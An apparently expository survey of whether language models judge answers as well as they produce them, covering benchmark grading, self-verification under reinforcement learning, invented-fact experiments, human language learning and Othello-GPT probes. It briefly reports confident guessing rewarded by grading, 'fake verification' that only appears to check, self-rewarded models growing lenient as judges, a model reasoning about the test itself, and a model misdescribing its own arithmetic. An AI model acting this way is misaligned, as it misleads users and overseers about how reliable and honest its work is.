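Automatic tests avoid the problem of human approval, but they can encourage guessing. Kalai and colleagues compare language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Most benchmarks grade this way. A model with a 25% chance of being right then earns 0.25 points on average by guessing and none by answering "I don't know".

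Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 of 100 questions and have a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. One responds "I don't know" to the other 40 and scores 60 with no errors. The other always guesses and scores 70 on average, with 30 errors, so a developer who chooses by benchmark score would pick it. If the benchmark deducted a point for each wrong answer, the second model's average score would fall to 40.

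Kalai and colleagues use this argument to explain why models still state falsehoods confidently after the later stages of training. The argument also implies that, under the usual grading, a model benefits from identifying which of its candidate answers is most likely to be right, but not from estimating whether that answer is likely enough to be worth giving. It should answer at 5% confidence just as it should at 95%. Reinforcement learning has the same effect if it gives one point for a right final answer and nothing otherwise.

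An overseer that must accept or reject a single piece of work needs exactly the judgement that this grading leaves unrewarded.

### Checking as a means to a right answer

A model that can try again has a use for that kind of judgement. Suppose its attempts at a problem are right with probability $a$. It checks each first attempt and starts again if the check finds a fault. The check flags a share $h$ of wrong attempts and a share $f$ of right ones. If a second attempt is as likely to be right as the first, the probability of a right final answer is

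$$a + a(1-a)(h-f)$$

When $a$ is 60%, a check that flags half of the wrong attempts and a tenth of the right ones raises the success rate to 69.6%. A check that flags right and wrong attempts equally often leaves the rate at 60%. So a reward that depends only on the final answer still favours checks that flag wrong attempts more often than right ones, and nobody has to label the checks.

The incentive is strongest for problems that the model solves about half the time. At a success rate of 95%, the same check adds only 1.9 percentage points. As a model improves on its training problems, it therefore has less to gain from better checking unless the developer supplies harder problems. The check also adds less if the model tends to repeat its mistake on the second attempt.

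The best-known example of checking that arose this way is R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover later models, DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from a base model without supervised fine-tuning. It rewarded the model only for right answers and for following the required format. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) cite DeepSeek's work among several studies in which models trained with checkable rewards began to check their own reasoning, a change sometimes called an "aha moment".

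The released model, R1, is a less clean example because DeepSeek first trained it on thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style, and later trained it for helpfulness and harmlessness (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). Even R1-Zero probably didn't learn to check its work from scratch, since Gandhi and colleagues found that reinforcement learning mostly strengthens habits a base model already has.

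Chen, Wang and colleagues cite later analyses suggesting that most of this checking is "fake verification", in which a model appears to go over its work but the step has little effect on the final answer. Rewarding the final answer does little to discourage this, because an empty check doesn't lower the reward if the answer stays the same. Training will make such checks more common if they happen to appear in successful attempts.

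### Does the checking carry over to other texts?

To judge someone else's solution, a model has to apply its checking to a text that it didn't write and give a verdict on it. Chen, Wang and colleagues tested this with three small Qwen2.5 models. They trained each one to solve mathematics problems by reinforcement learning, then asked it whether solutions by another model, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, were correct:

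| Model size | Correct verdicts before training | After training to solve problems |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45.6% | 46.0% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% |

The researchers conclude that learning to solve problems doesn't bring a matching improvement in judging, even on the same task. This fits the two smaller models well, but the largest model's judging improved by 4.4 points, nearly as much as the 5.0 points it gained from training aimed directly at verdicts. Three models are too few to show whether this is a trend with size.

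Two further tests gave results consistent with those from the smaller models. In one, the researchers gave models the start of a solution with mistakes inserted by GPT-4.1. Models trained to solve problems recovered only slightly more often than models without that training. In the other, the smallest model answered each question many times and judged its own answers. After it was trained to solve problems, using these judgments to help choose a final answer lowered accuracy on two of four benchmarks, by 1.2 and 2.2 points, and raised it on one, by 0.2. All of these experiments used small models and mathematics, so the results may not apply to frontier models, which have had far more reinforcement learning in many subjects.

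*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) covers more subjects. It began with one fine-tuned model of four billion parameters and used reinforcement learning to make several versions of it. Each version then judged its own work in mathematics, coding, science and instruction-following, seeing either the final answer alone or the full reasoning as well. The table gives the average scores:

| Reinforcement learning on | Judging the answer alone | Judging the full reasoning |
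|---|---|---|
| Nothing (fine-tuned only) | 71.8 | 83.3 |
| Mathematics | 76.8 | 77.0 |
| Coding | 73.9 | 77.5 |
| Science | 75.4 | 83.2 |
| Instruction-following | 77.4 | 79.0 |
| Tool use | 77.1 | 91.1 |
| All five together | 73.9 | 58.1 |

Models that performed better on the tasks tended to be better at judging answers alone (a correlation of 0.63) but worse at judging full reasoning (−0.53). The paper interprets the first result to mean that an intuitive kind of self-checking develops along with skill.

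A simpler explanation is that better models had fewer errors to catch. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the fine-tuned model answered 56.0% correctly and scored 72.9 when judging its answers. The version trained on mathematics answered 77.7% correctly and scored 81.2. If the judging scores are percentages of correct verdicts, a judge that accepted every answer would score the same as the model's accuracy. The fine-tuned model beat that baseline by about 17 points, and the version trained on mathematics beat it by only 3.5.

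The decline in judging full reasoning is harder to explain. For instruction-following, *To Mix or To Merge* suggests that judges approve a good plan in the reasoning and miss that the reply didn't carry it out. That can't explain the lowest score, 27.5, which came from the version trained on all five subjects. About 93.5% of its replies followed the instructions, so wrongly approving the rest would lower its score by at most about 6.5 points. It must have rejected most of its correct replies or failed to state its verdicts in a usable form. Reinforcement learning may therefore have damaged its ability to carry out the unfamiliar task of judging more than its ability to recognise a fault.

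Rewarding a model with its own verdicts doesn't easily solve this problem. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes how such a model can come to answer "yes" to almost everything when judging. It can raise its reward by writing better replies or by becoming a more lenient judge, and the training objective doesn't distinguish between the two. The model is also likely to be most overconfident when judging the kinds of reply it writes most easily.

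Mancoridis and colleagues found more hopeful evidence in two reasoning models, which almost never contradicted themselves about their own examples. But these two models differ from the others in more than their reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect. A reasoning model can also judge an answer by solving the problem again and comparing the results. This works when there is one right answer, and it improves as the model gets better at solving problems, but it helps little with an essay or a research plan that could be good in many ways.

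Results from the version trained on tool use in *To Mix or To Merge* suggest that the kind of task matters too. This version judged full reasoning better than any other, and better than the fine-tuned model in all four subjects, although its training included none of them. *To Mix or To Merge* attributes this to practice at reading the results of tool calls and deciding what to do next. Unlike a model that solves a mathematics problem alone, a model that uses tools has to read text it didn't write and work out whether its last step succeeded. If that explanation is right, training with checkable rewards teaches judgement that carries over to other subjects, provided the training task requires the model to evaluate something from outside its own reasoning. The evidence comes from only one small model judging its own work, and nobody has yet shown that the same training helps it judge the work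 of others.

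## Do people and models learn to judge before they learn to produce?

The evaluation deficit is relative to people, who usually learn to understand or recognise something before they can produce it. In experiments with invented facts, models could also recognise a new fact before they could state it, so training on text does not simply reverse the human order. In mathematics and puzzles, however, small models often produce some right answers without being able to tell them from wrong ones.

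### Understanding words before saying them

Infants know a few words long before they speak. *Word knowledge in six- to nine-month-old Norwegian infants?* describes earlier studies in which infants recognised their own names at four and a half months. At six months, infants who heard "mummy" looked more at a video of their mother than at one of their father. *Aberrant Development of Speech Processing in Young Children with Autism* describes experiments by Elika Bergelson and Daniel Swingley, among others, in which infants aged six to nine months looked at the right picture when they heard its name. Babbling begins only at around six months, and real words come later. The early effects are fragile, though, since the Norwegian infants in the first paper showed word knowledge only when word frequency gave them an additional cue.

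In a 1979 study, Helen Benedict followed eight children. They understood about 50 words at around 13 months and could say that many roughly five months later.

The first words infants say differ in type from the first words they understand, so spoken vocabulary doesn't simply follow understood vocabulary after a delay. Alcock (2017), in *Production Is Only Half the Story*, interviewed the parents of 208 infants aged 8 to 20 months who were growing up hearing one of two East African languages. Verbs made up less than 10% of the first words the infants said but 15% of the first words they understood. The 15% figure is less certain, because parents can hear what a child says but have to guess what the child understands.

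Understanding a word is different from judging whether somebody has used it correctly. In 1960, Jean Berko and Roger Brown described a child who offers a closer parallel. He called his toy fish a "fis", but objected when an adult copied this pronunciation and was satisfied only when the adult said "fish". He could hear an error that he couldn't yet avoid making. But he accepted the same error in his own speech, so even at this early stage he judged other people's pronunciation better than his own.

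Children seem to use pronouns correctly before they can interpret them correctly. Petra Hendriks and other linguists have studied children of about five who use "him" and "himself" correctly when they speak, but often take "The boy is washing him" to mean that the boy is washing himself. One explanation is that a listener has to consider what the speaker could have said instead. Adults infer, usually without noticing, that a speaker who meant the boy himself would have said "himself". A child who is speaking already knows the meaning and only has to find the word. Other researchers partly blame the tests, because children do better when the story makes it clear who "him" could be.

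### Recognition and recall

The same order appears in adult memory. People can often pick a name from a list when they couldn't recall it on their own. They can also predict this, which psychologists call the feeling of knowing.

Recognition can be easier even if both tasks use exactly the same memory. Suppose memory gives every possible answer a score. Wrong answers have scores that vary around 0, the right answer's score varies around 2, and both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A person who has to accept or reject a proposed answer can accept it if its score is above 1. To recall the answer from 1,000 possibilities, the right one has to beat all 999 others. The chances of success are

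$$P(\text{right verdict}) = \Phi(1) \approx 0.84, \qquad P(\text{right recall}) = \int \phi(s-2)\,\Phi(s)^{999}\,ds \approx 0.12$$

Here $\phi$ is the normal density and $\Phi(s)$ is the probability that one wrong answer scores below $s$. With the same memory, a person gives correct verdicts 84% of the time and recalls the right answer 12% of the time. As the person learns and the right answer's score rises from 0, verdicts therefore improve well before recall does. The advantage shrinks if there are fewer possible answers or if memory already gives the proposed wrong answer a high score.

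Some psychologists think recognition also draws on a separate sense of familiarity. But recognition isn't always easier than recall. In 1973 Endel Tulving and Donald Thomson showed that people given a good cue could recall words they had just failed to recognise in a list. Success depends on how well the test matches the way a person stored the word.

### Do experts understand what they produce?

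West and colleagues assume that people who write something well can nearly always answer questions about it. Everyday examples support a weaker claim, that people who produce good work can usually recognise faults in it but often can't explain them. Native speakers follow rules of grammar that few of them could state, but they notice when someone breaks one. The claim fits experts better than beginners who follow a procedure. A pupil can learn to divide fractions by turning the second one upside down and multiplying, without knowing why this works or noticing when the result is absurd.

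Even experts have trouble checking their own work. Authors overlook missing words because they read what they meant to write, which is why publishers employ proofreaders. None of this measures how often experts fail to understand what they have produced, so comparing people with models still relies partly on intuition about people.

### Teaching models invented facts

It is hard to test with real facts whether a model learns to judge before it learns to produce, because nobody outside the developer knows how often each fact appeared in training. In *The Future of Facts*, Tim Davidson, Anja Surina and Caglar Gulcehre avoided this problem by inventing 150 facts, such as that a drug named Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They wrote ten versions of each fact and fine-tuned eight models on them, one with 3 to 4 billion parameters and one with 11 to 14 billion from each of four families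 (Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2).

The training text contained only plain statements, without questions or verdicts. As training went on, the researchers asked each model to supply the missing half of a fact and, separately, to say whether a proposed answer was right. They asked for each verdict both as "is the answer correct?" and as "is the answer incorrect?", so that always agreeing wouldn't help.

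All eight models learned to verify the facts before they could generate them. At one stage, their verdicts were well above chance while their recall was still near zero. The gap usually closed with more training, although it persisted throughout training in the smallest Phi-4 model. The training loss fell steadily and did not reflect the gap opening or closing.

This counts against a simple version of the training explanation. Next-token prediction on statements alone improved the models' verdicts first, even though no statement came with a verdict. But supervised fine-tuning had already taught these models to answer questions about whether something is true. The experiment therefore shows the order in which a model learns to use a new fact, but gives little evidence about when it acquires the general skill of judging.

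The false answers also made verification easier. To test whether a model would wrongly associate the invented drug with other diseases, Davidson and colleagues asked whether Hoibalbali cures malaria. A model can reject that from what it knows about malaria, without remembering what Hoibalbali does cure. The researchers chose real diseases because nobody can say whether one invented drug also cures another invented disease. But a model that had only learned to pair invented names with each other would pass the test. A stricter version would state that each drug cures only one disease, then create false answers by swapping the drugs.

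### What survives further training

The researchers next trained the models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts from Wikipedia. The models soon lost most of their ability to generate the invented facts. Verification declined more slowly and levelled off well above recall, especially in the larger models and in those that had studied the invented facts for longer. The memory example above would also produce this pattern, because a weakened memory may still score the right answer above an unlikely alternative when it no longer ranks that answer first among thousands.

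In a third experiment, Davidson and colleagues rewrote every training sentence to give a new answer and continued training. When asked for the answer, the models gave the new one and almost never the old. When asked to verify an answer, they accepted both. Davidson and colleagues call this a "multi-verse" state. The training had made the new answer more probable, but no training sentence stated that the old one was now false.

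Accepting both answers can be correct. A disease can have two cures, and a sentence that begins "A cure for Blue Striped Axzazari is" leaves room for another. Accepting both is a mistake when a question has only one true answer at a time, such as who holds an office. Models could easily make this mistake with real news, because reports of a new office-holder seldom add that the previous one no longer holds the office.

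The researchers found a similar effect in much larger models using the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly chart of popular songs in the United States. They asked GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash whether a song had held a certain position in a certain week. For both models, the odds of rejecting a false claim were about 40% lower if the song had held that position in a nearby week than if it was another song from the top ten. The models had the most difficulty with songs from the weeks just before and after.

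### Basketball scores and share prices

Davidson and colleagues tested whether large commercial models show the same order. They used three kinds of fact from 2002 to 2024 that differ in how much people write about them: closing values of the S&P 500 share index, scores of NBA basketball games, and winning lottery numbers. For the least documented facts, the models could neither recall the answer nor judge it. For better documented facts they could judge but not recall, and for the best documented they could do both. The models reached this last stage earliest for the share index and never fully reached it for lottery numbers.

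For NBA games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 recalled the score 50% of the time. It accepted 80% of true scores and rejected 88% of false ones. If two people disagreed about a score and one of them was right, GPT-5.4 could judge each person's score separately. Assuming the two verdicts are independent, it would accept only the correct score in 70% of cases (0.80 × 0.88) and only the wrong one in 2.4%. In the rest, it would accept both or reject both.

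Some of the correct verdicts may be guesses. A model that can recall half of the scores and guesses at random on the rest would judge 75% correctly. GPT-5.4 averaged 84%, so it apparently recognised some scores that it couldn't recall. The researchers made the false scores by changing the true ones by up to 10 points, which can change the winner of a close game. In those cases, a model that recalled only who won could reject the false score without being able to produce the true one.

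Over all three kinds of fact, the advantage disappears once we allow for guessing. The table gives the averages for six models, with the smaller models of each family below the larger ones. The last column is the share of correct verdicts that recall and a coin toss would produce:

| Model | Facts recalled | True statements accepted | False statements rejected | Correct verdicts | Recall plus guessing |
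|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 82% | 64% | 73% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 30% | 71% | 54% | 63% | 65% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0% | 49% | 29% | 39% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 83% | 83% | 82.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 89% | 75% | 82% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 78% | 56% | 67% | 68% |

Every model except GPT-5.4 nano scores within two points of what recall plus guessing predicts. So although the raw gap between the two columns is 18 to 39 points, the averages don't show that models verify facts better than they recall them. This doesn't prove that the models recognise only what they can recall. They may misjudge some facts they can recall, as Oh and colleagues found with quiz questions, and make up for it by recognising some they can't.

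Refusals also widen the raw gap. GPT-5.4 nano declined to answer most recall questions on the less documented subjects, while no model declined to give a verdict. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes based its verdict on the test itself. In one reply it reasoned that statements like this usually come from an accurate dataset, and in another that such specific lottery numbers were probably made up to trick it.

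Davidson and colleagues conclude that distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's output, widens the gap between verifying and recalling. The raw gap does grow as the models get smaller, but GPT-5.4 nano recalls nothing and verifies worse than guessing, so its gap doesn't show an advantage in verifying. The Gemini results are more useful. In the smaller models, correct rejection of false statements fell from 83% to 56%, while acceptance of true ones fell only from 82% to 78%, so a test using only true statements would have missed most of the decline.

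### Cues and extra thinking

Calderon and colleagues found a similar difference between storing a fact and being able to recall it. They compared facts from the most and least visited fifths of the Wikipedia pages in their sample. Given the original passage up to the missing answer, Gemini 3 Pro completed 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. When asked ordinary questions about the facts it had completed, it recalled 84.6% of the popular ones but only 63.3% of the rare ones. The original passage is a strong cue, so the completion test resembles Tulving and Thomson's experiment as much as it resembles a recognition test.

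Calderon and colleagues found that letting reasoning models think before answering recovered 40 to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly. They compare this to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. But Davidson and colleagues found that raising the reasoning effort from low to medium left recall almost unchanged. The two results are compatible if most of the benefit comes from the first few steps of thought, since Calderon and colleagues compared thinking with no thinking. The studies also tested different kinds of facts. Thinking about related events may help a model recall a band's name but is unlikely to help it recall a lottery number.

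More effort did change GPT-5.4's verdicts, raising the share of true statements it accepted from 82% to 90% and lowering the share of false ones it rejected from 64% to 61%.

### Can a model improve by checking its own answers?

A user can propose an answer that a model would never have thought of. When a model checks its own work, every answer comes from the model itself. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured verification in this second situation. They had base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families write 128 answers to each question, judge every one, and keep those they rated best. If $J$ is average accuracy, $f$ is the model that writes and $f[w_g]$ is its output after model $g$ has filtered it, their measure is

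$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J(f[w_g]) - J(f)$$

Like Jiang and colleagues' comparison, this measures what judgement adds to a model's answers. The researchers also calculated a relative gain by dividing the gain on each question by the largest possible gain.

The gap was almost zero on quiz-style questions. Qwen-2 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters answered 14%, 29% and 41% of the questions correctly, and filtering never raised accuracy by a full percentage point. Song and colleagues suggest that filtering doesn't help here because checking a fact requires the same knowledge as stating it.

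This seems to contradict *The Future of Facts*. Davidson and colleagues reply that the gap closes once a model has seen a fact often enough, and that these questions may be about well-known facts. That can't be the whole explanation, because even the largest model got more than half of the questions wrong.

The two studies also measure different things. Song and colleagues' measure relies on filtering answers that the model has written, so it misses answers that the model can recognise but never produces, as with the half-learned invented facts. The wrong answers are also harder to spot, because they are the ones the model was most likely to give. A model can therefore have a large verification advantage on other people's statements and none on its own answers.

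On mathematics problems, filtering helped only models above a certain size. The smallest models solved some problems, but with nearly all of the checking methods they gained nothing from judging their own solutions. Among the larger models, with the more reliable methods, the relative gap grew steadily with pretraining compute. The gains were modest. In one comparison, three checking methods each raised the accuracy of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 by 2.1 to 2.5 points when used alone, and keeping only the answers that all three approved raised it by 3.7 points.

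In problem solving, models seem to learn to produce solutions before they learn to judge them, the reverse of the order for invented facts. Small models can solve some problems but can't yet usefully check the solutions. This evidence is indirect because it compares finished models of different sizes instead of following one model through training. Small models may also fail at checking because they can't follow the grading instructions. But following those instructions is part of judging, and a model that learns a new fact after instruction training can already do it.

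### Problems that are easier to check than to solve

Solving a Sudoku, like factoring a large number, takes much more work than checking the answer. Anyone can check a completed grid by looking for repeated digits.

Song and colleagues tested models on 288 four-by-four Sudokus. Qwen-2 with 72 billion parameters solved 8.8% of them, and filtering raised its accuracy to 25.8%. The three smaller Qwen-2 models solved between 0.6% and 2.1% and gained nothing from filtering. Most models could not do this easy check, even though some of them could improve on school mathematics, where checking is hardly easier than solving. Song and colleagues suspect that most models read many checked mathematics solutions during pretraining but few checked Sudokus. They offer this explanation only after the fact, but it is consistent with the idea that models lack examples of checking.

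*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* proves that a model can rank every correct answer above every incorrect one even though its chance of writing a correct answer has grown by no more than a fixed factor. The model ranks answers by its implicit reward, which is how much training has raised or lowered the probability of each answer. If its chance of writing a correct answer starts at one in a billion and the factor is ten, the model can judge perfectly while that chance is still at most one in a hundred million. The paper illustrates this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are hard to find but easy to check. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start.

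Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested a wider range of tasks, with 37 open models and nine benchmarks. They measured how much accuracy would rise if a model kept trying until a verifier accepted an answer:

$$\text{gain} = P(\text{right} \mid \text{accepted}) - P(\text{right})$$

Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, and a verifier accepts 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Then 82% of the accepted answers are right (0.54/(0.54 + 0.12)), a gain of 22 points.

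Gains were largest on two sets of mathematics problems, on Sudoku, and on a logic task that involves finding values that satisfy a list of conditions. They were smaller on tests of common sense and specialist knowledge, where checking an answer takes roughly the same knowledge as giving it. They were also smaller on matrix multiplication, which Lu and colleagues say has no shortcut for checking. Freivalds's algorithm does provide a quick check, by multiplying both sides by a random vector, but a model would have to use it without being told to.

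Models gained least from checking their own answers, and the strongest reasoning models gained almost nothing. The reasoning models may have already checked their answers while writing them. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of answers from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek's, compared with 1 or 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If this checking is real, it raises the generation score and leaves less for a separate check to add, so a small gain can mean that a model has learned to use its judgement while writing.

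The other, less reassuring reason is that stronger solvers were also more likely to accept their own wrong answers. Lu and colleagues examined two Qwen families before and after training for reasoning, and found that the training made this tendency worse, although it improved how well the models judged answers from other model families.

*Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models judge the individual steps of their own solutions to difficult open-ended mathematics problems, and human annotators decided which steps were correct. All three models judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. A model that accepted every step would get the same share right in both tasks, so the result shows only that the models rejected more wrong steps than correct ones. *Hard2Verify* treats it as a sign that verifying is easier than solving, which is a much stronger claim.

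### Judging quality

Davidson and colleagues distinguish three kinds of gap between generation and verification. The factual gap is the difference between recalling a fact and recognising it. The computational gap arises when solutions are easier to check than to find. The aesthetic gap concerns quality that nobody can measure objectively. For example, people can recognise Shakespeare's brilliance without being able to write like him.

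They argue that West and colleagues' paradox concerns a different class of task from the factual gap, so the two findings needn't conflict. But many of West and colleagues' tests don't fit any of the three kinds well. Judging whether a summary matches an article, or saying how often a character sketched a house, takes careful reading of a text in the prompt, with no need to recall a stored fact, search for a solution or have good taste. The evidence for a reversed human order is strongest on these tasks, and the experiments on invented facts don't test them.

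There is little evidence about aesthetic judgement in models. Davidson and several others found in an earlier study that models tend to prefer answers from stronger models to their own, although they can't write equally good ones. This resembles the human pattern of recognising quality before being able to produce it, but the cause could be simpler, such as a preference for longer or more polished answers, which stronger models often write. A test to distinguish these explanations would need pairs of answers in which the better one is also the plainer one.

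## Are models only imitating the surface of text?

A judge that prefers answers for their polish is responding to style, and some critics think language models respond to little else. On this view, a model learns which words go together, and people mistake its fluent output for understanding. We should then expect it to judge poorly, because judging requires understanding that it lacks.

### The argument from form

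Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), distinguish form, the observable side of language such as marks on a page, from meaning. They define meaning as a relation

$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

where $E$ is a set of expressions and $I$ a set of communicative intents, the things people use expressions to convey. To understand an expression is to recover the intent from it. Text supplies only the expressions, so they argue that a learner that sees nothing else can't learn the relation, however much text it reads.

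Their best-known illustration is an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two stranded people who exchange messages in English. The octopus is very good at statistics and learns to predict how one of them replies to the other. When it cuts the cable and takes that person's place, it can keep up small talk. When the other person describes a coconut catapult she has invented, it can answer "Cool idea, great job!", because that reply followed similar messages in the past. But when a bear chases her and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it can't give a useful answer.

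The reply about the catapult makes sense only because the reader supplies the meaning. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) similarly argue that people read any text by imagining an author with beliefs and intentions, so a language model's text looks coherent even if nobody meant anything by it. The paper calls a language model a "stochastic parrot" that stitches words together by their probabilities "without any reference to meaning".

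The argument could also explain why models evaluate worse than they generate, since judging would expose a lack of understanding that writing hides. A generous reader can make sense of a vague story and never notice what its writer failed to understand. But when a model calls a wrong summary correct, no generous reading can make that judgment right.

Early tests gave this view some support. Bender and Koller describe two studies of BERT, both on tasks that require judging text. In one, BERT did surprisingly well at assessing arguments until the researchers added negated versions of the examples, so that words like "not" no longer predicted the answer. Its accuracy then fell to chance. In the other, BERT relied largely on shared words to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and it did worse than chance on examples designed to make this shortcut fail.

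Bender and Koller limit their claim to systems trained only to predict text. They accept that a model might learn some aspects of meaning from photographs, from reading tests with marked answers, or from programs paired with examples of correct output. Preference training and checkable rewards also provide information beyond which words follow which, so the argument applies most directly to base models.

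### Ignorance or unused knowledge

A model could also judge badly even though it has the relevant knowledge and uses it in writing, because training has seldom required it to use that knowledge when judging. This narrower account and the surface-imitation account predict similar scores on many tests, so telling them apart requires evidence about what a model represents internally.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) looked for such evidence in Othello, a game in which players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line, and the trapped discs then change to the player's colour. One move can change many squares, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds which square.

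The researchers trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random legal games, each written as a list of moves. The training data did not include the board or the rules. The model's top-ranked next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check whether it had memorised games, they trained another copy only on games that began with three of the four possible opening moves. This copy made illegal moves only 0.02% of the time.

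They then trained probes to read the state of each square from the model's activations. The best probe misread 1.7% of squares, while similar probes on an untrained network misread roughly 25%. The probes were small networks, so they might have computed the board from the moves instead of finding it in the model, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions.

Editing the activations is a better test. Li and colleagues changed them until the probe reported a different state for one square, then let the model finish its prediction. If the internal board had no effect on the model's choice, the predicted moves should still have fitted the real game. Instead, they fitted the edited board:

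| Edited boards | Errors if predictions don't change | Errors after editing |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 that legal play can reach | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 that legal play can't reach | 2.59 | 0.06 |

Each error figure is the average number of illegal moves the model predicted plus legal moves it missed. The result in the second row is particularly hard to explain as memorization, because no game in the training data could have contained those positions.

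*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found a simpler representation than Li and colleagues had. Their linear probes had failed to classify discs as black or white, but linear probes can classify them as "mine" or "yours". This makes sense because the model predicts moves for both players in turn, and a move's legality depends on which discs belong to the player about to move.

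*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises several follow-up studies, which describe the model as updating its representation of the board and then working out the legal moves from it. One of these studies found linear board representations even in a single-layer transformer. In *MetaOthello* (2026), researchers trained models on more than one version of the rules and found that a probe trained on one version could steer a model's predictions in another.

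### What the Othello board does and doesn't refute

These experiments are strong evidence against the claim that next-token prediction can teach only associations between words. They don't refute Bender and Koller's claim about meaning, because the moves of an Othello game completely determine the board. The form already contained all the information. Text about coconuts doesn't determine what a coconut is in the same way, and Othello-GPT has never had to connect "C4" to a square on a wooden board.

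The claim about word associations matters more for explaining the evaluation deficit, because checking a summary against an article, or a step in a proof against the previous one, depends mostly on relations within the text. A model that can work out an Othello board from a list of moves could in principle work out who did what in a story.

Othello-GPT also shows that a model can have knowledge it can't express in a verdict. Its probabilities separate legal moves from illegal ones almost perfectly, but its vocabulary consists only of 60 moves, so it can't state that a move is illegal. Someone who tested it only by asking for verdicts would wrongly conclude that it had learned nothing about the rules.

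The AI researcher Andrew Ng cited the Othello work to support his view that language models build world models and, in a qualified sense, understand the world. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts this only for the domain where researchers have shown that the model uses the representation. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) applies a harder test, which is to train a model further on small new datasets from the same world and check whether what it learns fits that world's structure. Models trained on planetary orbits failed because they didn't apply Newton's mechanics when adapted to new physics tasks. A representation that helps with one kind of prediction may therefore be of little use for another, including predicting a verdict.

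### Planning and intermediate steps in large models

Othello-GPT is tiny and learned only one game, but researchers have found internal structure in commercial models too. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet whose first line ends with "grab it". Before the model began the second line, its activations represented "rabbit" and "habit" as possible endings. When the researchers suppressed the representation of "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit".

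Researchers asked a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The model represented Texas as an intermediate step before answering Austin, and when they replaced that representation with one for California, the answer changed to Sacramento. A model that had only memorised which words go with "Dallas" wouldn't respond to the edit this way.

A third case shows why internal skill doesn't guarantee good judgement. The model added two-digit numbers by combining an estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school and the typical explanation in human text. It had apparently learned to add from one kind of training example and to explain addition from another.

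The researchers report that their method gives a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples show that planning and intermediate reasoning occur in a large model, but not how often.

### Whose judgement does a model give?

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, offers a third account, in which a model trained on text by many authors learns to infer what kind of author wrote the text so far and continues it based on what that author would be likely to believe and want. Joshi and colleagues later tested a version of this idea in their work on truthful personas.

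Andreas demonstrates this with an artificial encyclopedia. A third of its articles come from authors who believe one set of statements, a third from authors who believe another, and a third from authors who believe both sets, even where they conflict. He trained a small network on 10,000 articles without author labels. The articles it generated were split almost evenly among the three types. A linear probe of the network's state halfway through an article identified the type of author with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's initial state to the average state for the first type, 89% of the articles it generated were consistent with that type.

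This network has no fixed position on a disputed statement, because what it writes depends on which author it is imitating. If chatbots work similarly, whether a model "can judge" an essay depends on whose judgement the prompt calls for. A model imitating the third kind of author would accept two conflicting claims, much as the models in *The Future of Facts* accepted both an old answer and its replacement.

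Andreas cites evidence from a real model tested on TruthfulQA. With an ordinary prompt, about 38% of its answers were truthful. A prompt that attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith raised this to 58%, and one containing conspiracy theories lowered it below 20%. Neither prompt gave information about the test questions. Some of the improvement may come from answers that avoid making any claim, which the test also counts as truthful. Even with the better prompt, 42% of the answers were wrong, so choosing a more reliable author doesn't supply knowledge that the model lacks.

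### Defining a concept without being able to use it

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* fits none of these accounts neatly. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams can test people's understanding because people misunderstand concepts in predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get both the definition and the examples wrong. They use the term "keystone" for a set of questions that only a person who understands the concept would get entirely right. A model has potemkin understanding if it passes the keystone but misapplies the concept.

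They used definitions as keystones for 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. Models that had defined a concept correctly then had to classify examples, write their own under added constraints, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit. The table gives failure rates for three of the seven models and the average for all seven. In the first column, 1 is equivalent to guessing:

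| Model | Classifying | Generating | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| All seven | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

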